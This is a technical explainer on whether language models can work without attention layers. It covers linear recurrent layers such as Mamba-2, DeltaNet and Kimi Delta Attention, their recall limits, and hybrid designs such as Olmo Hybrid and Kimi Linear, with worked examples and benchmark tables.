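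## Can a language model do without attention?

Some language models have no attention layers. In comparisons with equal training data and up to 8 billion parameters, the best of them do about as well as transformers on most tests, but they are worse at finding and repeating details from earlier in the text. Most of these models use recurrent layers, which summarise the preceding text in a state of fixed size.

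### Why older recurrent networks lost

A classical recurrent layer updates its state h with a rule such as

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

where xₜ is the current token's vector, W and U are learned matrices, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh acts on the previous state, the only way to get the hundredth state is to compute the 99 before it. A training text of 4,096 tokens therefore takes each layer 4,096 steps in a row, which leaves most of a parallel chip idle.

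Modern recurrent layers drop the function around the previous state, which makes the update linear:

sₜ = aₜ sₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Here aₜ and bₜ depend only on the current token. Any two steps now merge into a single step of the same form:

s₂ = (a₂a₁) s₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A chip can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 12 rounds for 4,096 tokens. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), this linear gating is what lets modern recurrent networks train in parallel. When the model writes text, the layer goes back to one update per token, and the millionth token takes no more computation than the first.

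In return, the layer has less control over its memory. An LSTM uses both the new token and its previous state to determine what to keep. In a linear layer, aₜ and bₜ can't depend on the state, so what the layer keeps is determined by the token's vector alone.

### Linear attention as a running sum

Ordinary attention has to keep every key because softmax raises e to the power of each query-key product, and that can't be separated into one factor for the query and another for the key. Without softmax and the division by √d, the output at token t is

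oₜ = Σ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ

The sum on the right no longer contains the query. Each vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix that holds every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. The layer can add these matrices to a running total, S, and then discard the keys and values:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

This is *linear attention*. Its weakness is that values stored under overlapping keys interfere with each other. Suppose that keys have two numbers and values have one, so that the state has two numbers. The layer stores the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and the value 1 under the key (0, 1), which gives the state (2, 1). A query equal to either key returns the right value. The layer then stores 7 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys. The state becomes (2, 1) + 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6.2, 6.6). A query equal to the new key now returns 9 instead of 7, and a query equal to the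 first key returns 6.2 instead of 2.

Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, identify this interference as the main problem that newer recurrent layers try to solve. One remedy is to let old content fade. Mamba-2 multiplies each head's state by a number αₜ between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

DeltaNet uses the *delta rule* instead. It first reads what the state already returns for the new key, and then adds only the difference:

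Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The number βₜ sets how much of the difference to write. The rule still multiplies the old state by a matrix that depends only on the current token, so the layer can train in parallel. Gated DeltaNet applies the decay, then the delta rule. The table shows what each rule does with the third item in the example when α = 0.5 and β = 1.

| Update rule | State | New key returns (should be 7) | First key returns (should be 2) |
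|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | (6.2, 6.6) | 9 | 6.2 |
| With decay | (5.2, 6.1) | 8 | 5.2 |
| Delta rule | (5, 5) | 7 | 5 |
| Decay and delta rule | (4.6, 5.3) | 7 | 4.6 |

The delta rule always recalls the newest item correctly when β is 1, but every rule recalls the first item inaccurately. Two numbers can't hold three independent associations, so at least one will be recalled with some error.

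Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi K3, refines Gated DeltaNet by giving each dimension of the key its own decay, so the layer can discard one kind of information quickly and keep another for a long time. Gated DeltaNet-2 also has separate controls for how much to erase and how much to write.

### How much memory a fixed state saves

In an attention layer with 32 query heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, where each key or value has 128 two-byte numbers, every token adds 2 × 8 × 128 numbers, or 4,096 bytes, to the KV cache. A recurrent layer with 32 heads has 32 states of 128 × 128 numbers, which take 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes).

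| Tokens in the text | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 MiB | 1 MiB |
| 32,768 | 128 MiB | 1 MiB |
| 1,048,576 | 4,096 MiB | 1 MiB |

Real layers use similar amounts of memory. Merrill and colleagues give the same 128 MiB for an attention layer of this kind at 32,768 tokens, and 1.05 MiB for a Gated DeltaNet layer in their own model. A sliding-window layer that keeps the last 4,096 tokens takes 16 MiB.

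Recurrent layers have a much smaller memory advantage over the most compressed forms of attention. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token across all its layers, excluding its sliding windows. Forty recurrent layers of the size above would take 40 MiB, which V4.1-Flash's cache reaches only at about 47,000 tokens. At a million tokens the cache takes 890 MiB, so recurrent layers would still save a lot of memory on very long texts.

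### Copying from a fixed state

A state of fixed size can't store a text of unlimited length, and *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on copying from this limit. A state of 10 bits, for example, has 1,024 possible settings, but there are 26³, or 17,576, strings of three letters, so most strings must share a setting with others. However the model uses its state, it can reproduce at most 1,024 of the strings correctly, or about 6%. In general, copying a random text of L tokens from a vocabulary of D takes a state of about L × log₂ D bits.

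Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a transformer with only two layers can copy very long random texts by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and outputting the token that came next. Trained transformers seem to use the same method. When the researchers put the same run of five or more letters at two places in a string, accuracy dropped, as we would expect if the model sometimes continued from the wrong place.

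Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM with 40 million, to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the best recurrent model, and the LSTM never learned the task. In another test, every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters and then had to copy longer ones. The recurrent models failed almost as soon as the strings passed 50 letters. One transformer remained nearly perfect at 1,000 letters, but it used a position encoding designed for the task, and transformers with the usual rotary encoding did much worse.

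The gap also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues tested Mamba models and Pythia transformers trained on the same data by giving them a made-up phone book and asking for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size.

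These models failed because they didn't use the space they had, not because they reached the storage bound. A list of 70 phone-book entries is far too short to fill the state. By the same formula, the 1 MiB state of a single layer in the memory example has enough bits for about 537,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

A more recent proof, in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), concerns multi-step reasoning in the form of chains of lookups, where each result determines the next. Three layers of full attention can complete a chain of two lookups, but one layer of full attention followed by 4,096 layers of linear attention cannot. The result has little direct bearing on real models because it applies only when the text has more tokens than the product of the number of heads, the head size and the bits per number, raised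 to the power 1,024. Even if that product were only 2, the text would need more than 10³⁰⁷ tokens.

### The recall gap in ordinary text

Ordinary text often repeats itself. Once an article has mentioned "Tim Rice", a good model should assign "Rice" a high probability the next time "Tim" appears. To measure how much such recall matters, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data (*Zoology*, 2023). They separated out the 6.4% of tokens that complete a word pair that had already appeared in the passage but was rare in the training data. The table shows the perplexity of four models with about 360 million parameters (lower is better).

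| Layer | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV (recurrent) | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena (convolutions with gating) | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| Long convolutions without gating | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

On average, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the gated designs. RWKV was slightly better than attention on the other tokens, so its whole deficit came from recall. A Hyena model 20 times as large as a 70-million-parameter transformer still did worse on recall tokens, with a perplexity of 3.43 compared with the transformer's 2.41.

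Arora and colleagues were surprised because earlier gated designs had solved small artificial recall tasks perfectly. Each text in those tasks contained one question, always at the same position, and used only a few different tokens. Real passages require many recalls at varying distances. Hyena's convolutions combine tokens at distances fixed during training, so they can't adjust to where a name occurs. The newer recurrent layers can adjust because their gates, keys and values depend on the text.

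*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) repeated the measurement with these newer layers in models of about 340 million parameters. Kimi Delta Attention did best, with a loss on recall tokens 0.12 nats higher than softmax attention's. The gap for RWKV in 2023 was 0.65 nats. The two studies used different texts, but a difference that large probably reflects real progress.

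The remaining gap is mostly at long range. When the earlier mention was at least 512 tokens back, Kimi Delta Attention's loss was 0.33 nats higher than the transformer's, compared with 0.07 for nearer mentions. On all other tokens, its loss was 0.02 lower. Because recall tokens made up only 1.7% of this text, Kimi Delta Attention's average loss was slightly better than the transformer's.

Attention's advantage also depends on how the user asks, and is clearest when the prompt gives the model an exact cue to match. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in documents with different ones, so that the models couldn't rely on facts from training. On one set of trivia questions, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8% and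 60.3%.

### Is the state too small, or badly used?

To find out how much a recurrent layer can hold, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models only on recall. The models retrieved about one association for every 32 to 36 numbers in the state. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. By this ratio, a single layer of their language models should be able to retrieve about 3,600 associations. In a test with 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token text, a DeltaNet layer retrieved 3,442.

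Ordinary training doesn't bring out this ability. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their language models a passage followed by a repeat of it, and measured how many of the repeated tokens the models predicted correctly. With passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer got 95% right and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet barely beat the 50% it could guess without having seen the passage. After extra training on copying alone, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8% with a state of the same size. But its accuracy on text it hadn't seen before fell from 49% to 22%, which would make it useless as a language model.

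Lindqvist and Orvieto used a gentler method that worked better. They repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave extra weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a long context than with a short one. When trained this way from start to finish, Kimi Delta Attention scored 48.9% at extracting facts from documents, close to the 52.1% of a normally trained transformer, but its perplexity on two language tests rose by 1.8 on average. Transformers also improved with this training, so the gap narrowed partly because the transformer in the comparison did not receive it.

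Decay may be part of the problem. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention got 3,743 right and Kimi Delta Attention only 1,988, because many of its dimensions kept erasing what they had stored. Yet Kimi Delta Attention was the best of the recurrent layers on ordinary text, where forgetting usually helps because not every token matters.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found another cause, unrelated to the size of the state. They gave a general-purpose Mamba-2 model with 8 billion parameters the phone-book task with the question first, so it had to remember only one number. Small recurrent models trained specifically on a similar task had done this perfectly in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, but the large model still did badly on long phone books.

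Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the model's accuracy on long phone books. To see why, Yarden and colleagues looked at the gates, which set how strongly each layer writes a token into its state and how much old content it keeps. They recorded the gate values for the number's ten digits in the marked version and inserted them into a run on the unmarked version, which raised accuracy almost to the marked version's level. When they simply made those gates larger, the model was nearly perfect.

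The model therefore has enough memory but identifies what to store too late. A token's vector took nearly ten layers to show that the entry was the one in the question, and the gates took several more layers to respond. By then, the tokens had passed through some of the layers that matter most for storing the number. Parallel training probably causes this delay. A gate that could also read the state, as in an LSTM, might detect the right entry within the same layer, but the layer would have to process tokens one at a time again.

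### What recurrent layers can do better

Suppose a program sets five variables, a to e, to the numbers 0 to 4 and then swaps pairs of them many times. Predicting the final value of a requires tracking every swap in order. Each layer of a transformer can look at all the swaps at once, but the number of layers stays the same however many swaps there are. According to a 2024 proof by Merrill and others, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for programs of every length. The proof assumes that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the length of the input. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

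Some recurrent layers can solve it, but Mamba can't, because it only shrinks the numbers in its state and never exchanges them. The delta rule can exchange them if β is allowed to reach 2 instead of 1, as Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025. Before writing anything new, the delta rule multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. For the key k = (1, −1)/√2, this matrix is

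- ½ ½ / ½ ½ when β = 1, which turns the pair (3, 8) into (5.5, 5.5) and loses the difference between them;
- 0 1 / 1 0 when β = 2, which turns (3, 8) into (8, 3).

Merrill and colleagues trained small models on such programs. Gated DeltaNet with the wider range of β stayed almost perfect at up to 128 updates, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. With the usual range, Gated DeltaNet got 22% right at 128 updates, about the same as guessing among five values. When the models instead had to look up one bit in a list of 128, the transformer was almost perfect and the recurrent model got 68%, where guessing gives 50%. A list of 128 bits would fit into eight 16-bit numbers, so storage was again not the limit.

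In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) extended Kimi Delta Attention so that a single layer can also rotate its state. Rotations are useful for anything that repeats in a cycle. For example, a layer can keep track of the day of the week by turning part of its state a seventh of a circle for each day.

These abilities haven't yet made much difference to language modelling. At 1.3 billion parameters, the extended layer did about as well as ordinary Kimi Delta Attention. In Merrill and colleagues' attention-free models, Gated DeltaNet did as well with the usual range of β as with the wider one. They report that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all use the usual range. Transformers can also get around their limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each written token goes back into the model as input, so a longer answer allows more steps in sequence. The advantage of recurrent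 layers therefore matters most when a model has to answer immediately.

### The largest models without attention

Good recurrent layers can match or beat attention on average in models with up to about a billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues trained models at seven sizes and measured how well they predicted the text of maths, coding and question-answering tests, in bits per byte (lower is better).

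| Layer | 60 million | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |

Gated DeltaNet was ahead at every size, but its lead shrank from 0.075 to 0.005. It also had more parameters than the transformer at the same nominal size, which may account for some of the lead. A scaling law fitted to the loss of the same models instead implies that Gated DeltaNet improves relative to the transformer as size increases, needing about 1.2 times as many training tokens at 1 billion parameters but about 0.6 times as many at 70 billion. However, the 70-billion estimate is a long extrapolation from models of 1 billion parameters, and the fitted exponents were too uncertain to distinguish the designs. Siems and colleagues also report that their recurrent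 models beat transformers at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest controlled comparison. The team, at the chip maker Nvidia, trained Mamba, Mamba-2 and a transformer, each with a little over 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained Mamba-2 and the transformer on 3.5 trillion tokens, leaving out the original Mamba because it ran almost three times slower than Mamba-2. By the rule of six, the longer Mamba-2 run took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, a little over half as many as training GPT-3.

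| Training tokens | Model | MMLU, with five examples | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion | Transformer | 46.3 | 67.9 |
| 1.1 trillion | Mamba | 28.0 | 68.1 |
| 1.1 trillion | Mamba-2 | 29.2 | 68.6 |
| 3.5 trillion | Transformer | 50.1 | 68.1 |
| 3.5 trillion | Mamba-2 | 48.7 | 70.6 |

After the shorter run, both Mamba models scored close to chance on MMLU, although they matched the transformer on the other tests. MMLU answers are letters, so the model has to connect the right answer with its label in the prompt. More training almost closed the gap, and Mamba-2 scored 1.6 points higher than the transformer when the prompt contained no examples. The longer run also used a larger batch and a higher learning rate, so the extra text may not be the only reason for the improvement. Mamba-2 had difficulty looking up numbers in a phone book after both runs.

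Later models without attention have stayed at about this size. Merrill and colleagues tested two of them, Falcon Mamba and xLSTM 7B, against Ai2's transformer Olmo 3. All three have about 7 billion parameters, but their developers trained them on different data. The RULER tests measure how well a model finds and combines information in long texts.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Falcon Mamba | xLSTM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
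| Training tokens | 6 trillion | 6 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Mathematics | 54.6 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Multiple-choice science | 66.2 | 64.2 | 36.9 |
| RULER, about 4,000 tokens | 94.9 | 68.2 | 28.6 |
| RULER, about 16,000 tokens | 84.1 | 23.8 | 12.4 |
| RULER, about 32,000 tokens | 78.3 | 4.7 | – |

Falcon Mamba nearly matches transformers on multiple-choice questions but does far worse on long texts, as in the controlled experiments. Its weaker math results could easily be due to its training data.

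The xLSTM scores look too low to be a fair measure of the design. The model got 19.7% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, while the baseline transformer in Tencent's 2026 audit got 42% with about a sixth of the parameters. Merrill and colleagues had to run xLSTM with older software than the other models, so a technical fault may have lowered its results. Better evidence about its efficiency comes from the scaling study by Beck and colleagues, in which xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer at every compute budget. However, that study measured average loss, which is a weak indicator of recall.

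RWKV, the other long-running attention-free project, has also changed its design. In tests of models with up to 7 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues found that an earlier version got much worse as the number of things to recall in one text increased, while transformers held steady. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that updates its state with a variant of the delta rule. Merrill and colleagues list RWKV-7 among the recurrent designs that can track changing states. Its state still has a fixed size, so the limit on exact copying remains.

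No model without attention is known to have matched the leading transformers. There is also no fair comparison at their scale. The largest models in Waleffe and colleagues' test had 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 340 times as many. The test's results suggest that a much larger attention-free model could be good at general knowledge but still unreliable with long documents. Developers who want the efficiency of recurrent layers have mostly avoided that risk by keeping attention in some layers.

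### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models, a different kind of alternative, change how a model produces text but usually keep the transformer block. An ordinary model writes one token at a time, whereas a typical diffusion model starts with a row of hidden tokens and fills in several on each pass. Its training resembles BERT's.

In a diffusion language model, the network that fills in the tokens is generally a transformer without the causal mask. It can produce several tokens per pass, but each pass reprocesses many positions, and an ordinary KV cache doesn't help, for the same reason as in BERT. If diffusion models replaced the models behind today's chatbots, text would no longer be generated left to right, but the models would probably still use attention.

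## Do models that keep only some attention layers match full transformers?

Most layers in a hybrid model are recurrent, and the rest use attention. In controlled comparisons of models with up to 48 billion parameters, the best hybrids match or slightly beat transformers on most tests. There is strong evidence that hybrids use fewer computing resources to run on long texts, and fairly good evidence that they perform as well as transformers. The claim that they learn more from the same training compute is newer and less certain.

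### Three recurrent layers to one attention layer

Most recent hybrids repeat a group of four blocks, three with a recurrent layer in place of attention and one with attention. Kimi K3's 69 recurrent and 24 attention layers would make 23 such groups, with one attention layer left over.

A few attention layers can restore recall because recurrent layers can do one step of it and attention layers the other. In the earlier example of recalling "1987" from "Ann", a recurrent layer can copy "Ann" into the vector for "1987", because its state still holds the previous token. When "Ann" appears again, even 50,000 tokens later, an attention layer can find that vector, because it stores a separate key and value for every token. The residual connection then passes the year to all later layers, so they don't have to look it up again.

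In Merrill and colleagues' bit-lookup test, a hybrid always answered correctly, unlike the purely recurrent model. The table adds a hybrid to their comparison of language models, measured in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Layers that move information between tokens | 760 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.722 | 0.677 |
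| Three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer | 0.717 | 0.669 |

The best ratio of recurrent to attention layers depended on model size. In models with up to 190 million parameters, seven to one did as well as three to one, or better. From 600 million upwards, three to one was usually best, and an even split did worse. Spreading the attention layers through the stack worked better than grouping them in the middle. These choices mattered less than building a hybrid at all, since every evenly spaced mixture of Gated DeltaNet and attention clearly beat the transformer at the larger sizes.

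The type of recurrent layer also mattered, so a result for one hybrid may not apply to others. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers scored 0.698 at 1 billion parameters, worse than the transformer.

### How much cheaper is a hybrid to run?

A hybrid saves memory because fewer of its layers need a KV cache. Suppose a model has 32 layers, an attention layer stores 4,096 bytes per token, and a recurrent layer has a fixed state of 1 MiB. A text of 1,048,576 tokens takes 128 GiB if every layer uses attention, but 32 GiB plus 24 MiB for the recurrent states if only 8 layers do. The saving can't exceed a factor of four, however long the text, because the 8 attention layers still store keys and values for every token.

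The hybrid saves much less memory when compared with a transformer that already uses sliding windows in three quarters of its layers. At these sizes, a window of 4,096 tokens takes 16 MiB per layer. The hybrid uses 26% less memory at 32,768 tokens, but only 1% less at a million tokens.

The remaining attention layers also take up much of the generation time. In *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026) restricted these layers in already trained models. Each restricted layer attended only to the first 256 tokens, a window of recent tokens, and older passages that seemed relevant. With 256,000 tokens of context, the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B then generated text 2.2 times as fast. The full-attention layers must therefore have taken at least 55% of the original time, although they are a minority of the model's layers.

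Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original on average across 21 sets of long texts, none longer than 64,000 tokens. The full-attention layers of these hybrids evidently process far more text than such tests require. On short texts, the restricted models were slower than the originals because selecting the passages takes time.

Recurrent layers also need fairly long texts to be more efficient than full attention. Haohai Sun, who led the initial training of the Chinese company MiniMax's M2 model, puts the theoretical crossover at a few thousand tokens in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun warns that immature software can keep developers from reaching this point in practice.

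### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues' Olmo Hybrid is the best-documented test of whether a hybrid also learns more from the same training. Ai2 trained the 7.0-billion-parameter model on up to 6 trillion tokens and designed it to be as close as possible to its 6.8-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3. Both models use full attention in a quarter of their layers. The remaining layers use sliding-window attention in Olmo 3 and Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid. A Gated DeltaNet layer needs more parameters than an attention layer of the same dimensions, so the team cut the number of heads from 32 to 30 and shortened the keys.

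Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. The two models trained at about the same speed, so Olmo 3 needed about 1.5 and 2 times as much compute, respectively. Compute budgets grow by that much in roughly four to six months. Scores on particular skills were less consistent.

| Test | Olmo 3 after main training | Olmo Hybrid after main training | Olmo 3, final base model | Olmo Hybrid, final base model |
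|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple-choice science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| LBPP (coding) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |

After the main training stage, Olmo Hybrid was better than Olmo 3 at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code and general questions. The final version of Olmo Hybrid led in all five broad categories, though it still did slightly worse on LBPP, a coding test that Ai2 had not used while developing Olmo 3. But the two models' later training differed in more than architecture. For Olmo Hybrid, Ai2 doubled the batch size, changed the data slightly, and merged the results of two separate runs, as it had for a larger version of Olmo 3.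 The mixed results from the end of the main stage are therefore better evidence about the architecture.

Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 on the RULER long-text tests at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. More than half of that gain depends on a second change, removing rotary position encoding before the long-text training. When Olmo Hybrid kept rotary encoding and used the same long-text method as Olmo 3, it scored 76.9. With either method, Olmo Hybrid scored about 3 points lower than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens.

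The baseline, Olmo 3, has sliding windows in 75% of its layers, so the experiment shows that Gated DeltaNet can work better alongside full attention than sliding windows do. It doesn't show that the hybrid beats a model with full attention in every layer. Such a model would probably have scored close to Olmo 3 on short texts, since Google found that sliding windows hardly affected Gemma 3's quality, but it might have been much harder to beat on long texts.

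### Does the advantage hold at larger sizes?

Merrill and colleagues fitted the usual scaling law to each design to estimate how the advantage changes with scale. They trained models of seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss at five points in each run. All designs used the same data and optimiser settings.

The team first fitted all five constants freely. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable between designs, but the other constants were too uncertain to compare. The team therefore set both exponents to 0.22 for every design and refitted the other three constants.

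| Constant | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter coefficient, A | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Data coefficient, B | 94.9 | 83.7 |
| 95% interval for B | 88.7 to 102.0 | 80.2 to 87.1 |

The hybrid's data coefficient is 12% lower, and the two intervals don't overlap. If nothing else differed, the hybrid would need about 1.8 times fewer tokens to bring the data term to the same value ((94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8). The free fit gives similar savings for reaching a fixed loss, from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion.

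The intervals may be too narrow. The 35 measurements for each design come from only seven training runs, and those from the same run tend to be high or low together. Merrill and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the measurements, which can understate the uncertainty if the method treats all the measurements as independent.

Forecasts for large models are less certain still. At 10²² operations, the free fit predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's, so it includes zero. The fit predicted the losses of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%. But its prediction for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 0.03 too high, an error about as large as the gap between the two designs at 7 billion parameters.

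The hybrid's advantage didn't grow with size in the small models' test results either. Its lead over the transformer fell from 0.030 bits per byte at 760 million parameters to 0.013 at 1 billion, though this is only one increase in size and the drop may be noise. The 7-billion-parameter run is the best evidence that the benefit survives at a larger size.

### Can expressive power explain the gain?

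Merrill and colleagues think hybrids learn faster because they can carry out computations that neither attention nor recurrent layers can do alone. Suppose a program contains a long list of bits and five variables that point to positions in the list. It swaps the variables' values many times and then returns the bit that one of them points to. Tracking the swaps is hard for attention, and looking up the bit in a long list is hard for a recurrent layer. A hybrid can track the swaps with recurrent layers and look up the bit with attention. The team proved that a hybrid can solve this problem at any length and that a recurrent model can't. Their proof that a transformer can't relies on the same unproved assumption as the earlier result on swaps.

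In small experiments, the hybrid solved the combined problem almost perfectly, while the transformer and the recurrent model got worse as the problem became longer. The hybrid needed the version of Gated DeltaNet that can exchange two values. Without that version, its accuracy at 128 swaps fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most text contains no such programs, so the team also had to explain how this ability could lower the average loss. They extended a 2023 theory by Michaud and others, which treats language as a large collection of separate skills, some much more common than others. A model learns a skill after seeing enough relevant tokens, T. The extension adds that some skills don't fit the architecture. The model can only approximate those by memorising many cases, which takes more tokens, T′. If a share ε of all skills is of this kind, and the model eventually learns them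 equally well, the data coefficient is proportional to

(1 − ε)T^β + εT′^β

The exponent β depends only on how quickly skills become rarer, not on the architecture. A more expressive design therefore lowers the data coefficient and leaves the exponent unchanged, which is what the team measured.

However, the theory explains the measured ratio of 94.9 to 83.7 only if a transformer can't express a large share of skills. Suppose the hybrid can express every skill, and a transformer needs ten times as many tokens for the skills it can't express. Then the transformer would have to be unable to express about 20% of all skills. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens, the share would still be about 8%. It seems unlikely that so much of ordinary language requires anything like tracking swaps.

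Other results count against the explanation. Merrill and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet scales about equally well without the ability to exchange values, and they acknowledge that this may conflict with the theory. Olmo Hybrid was worse at code after its main training, although the extra ability should help most with code. A simpler possibility is that the recurrent layers predict ordinary tokens slightly better, as Lindqvist and Orvieto found for Kimi Delta Attention, while the attention layers handle recall. More stable training may also contribute.

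### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

Two other controlled comparisons used baselines with full attention in every layer. Nvidia's 2024 study of Mamba, by Waleffe and colleagues, included a hybrid with about 8 billion parameters, trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens as the baseline transformer. Only 4 of the hybrid's 28 layers that move information between tokens used attention. The hybrid still beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

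Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* report (2025) describes a larger comparison with a newer recurrent layer. The baseline used multi-head latent attention in every layer, and the hybrid replaced three quarters of those layers with Kimi Delta Attention. Both were mixtures of experts with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro against the baseline's 47.2, and 84.3 against 81.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens. It also cut the KV cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a context length of a million tokens.

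This is the strongest evidence of equal quality, because the baseline could read every earlier token in every layer. The gain in training efficiency was more modest, with a compute multiplier of about 1.16 in Moonshot's scaling experiments, equal to little more than a month of growth in compute budgets. Moonshot also had a stake in the result because it designed the new layer.

Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest open model, which shows that hybrids can be trained at that scale. Moonshot (Kimi, 2026) reports that its scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, Kimi K2. But Moonshot credits better data and training methods as well as the new architecture, which also includes attention residuals and a sparser mixture of experts. If Kimi Linear's factor of 1.16 and the factor of 1.25 that Moonshot measured for attention residuals both carried over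 in full, together they would account for a factor of about 1.45, leaving about 1.7 for everything else.

Moonshot reported that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest closed models at the time, but beat the other models in its tests. This is weak evidence about hybrids, because K3 differed from the two closed models in data, training and probably compute, and their architectures are secret.

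K3.1 Pro made K3's 24 attention layers sparse in November 2026. According to Raschka, a learned indexer selects at most 2,048 positions for each new token, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. Unselected positions stay in memory, and the indexer can select them for later tokens, so the model can still look up any earlier detail. The change reduces the computation in the attention layers, which Batista and colleagues found so computationally demanding in other hybrids.

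### Who has adopted hybrids?

Several large developers now use some version of this design.

- **Qwen3.5.** Alibaba's models combine Gated DeltaNet with attention. The version with 27 billion parameters has full attention in 16 of its 64 layers.
- **Nemotron 3 Ultra.** This is the largest model in an Nvidia family that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention.
- **GLM-5.3-Flash.** Raschka describes it as a combination of Kimi Delta Attention with latent and sparse attention.
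- **AliceAI.** The Russian company Yandex uses 36 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 12 of full attention in a model with 80 billion parameters.

Adoption shows that developers consider the design good enough, but a controlled test is stronger evidence of quality. For example, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Yandex started from the Qwen3-Next design, which is already a hybrid, so its tests compare hybrids with each other, not with a full transformer.

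### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax was early to build a large hybrid model but later abandoned the design. MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, used seven layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule, for each layer of full attention. M2, a 230-billion-parameter model from October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers.

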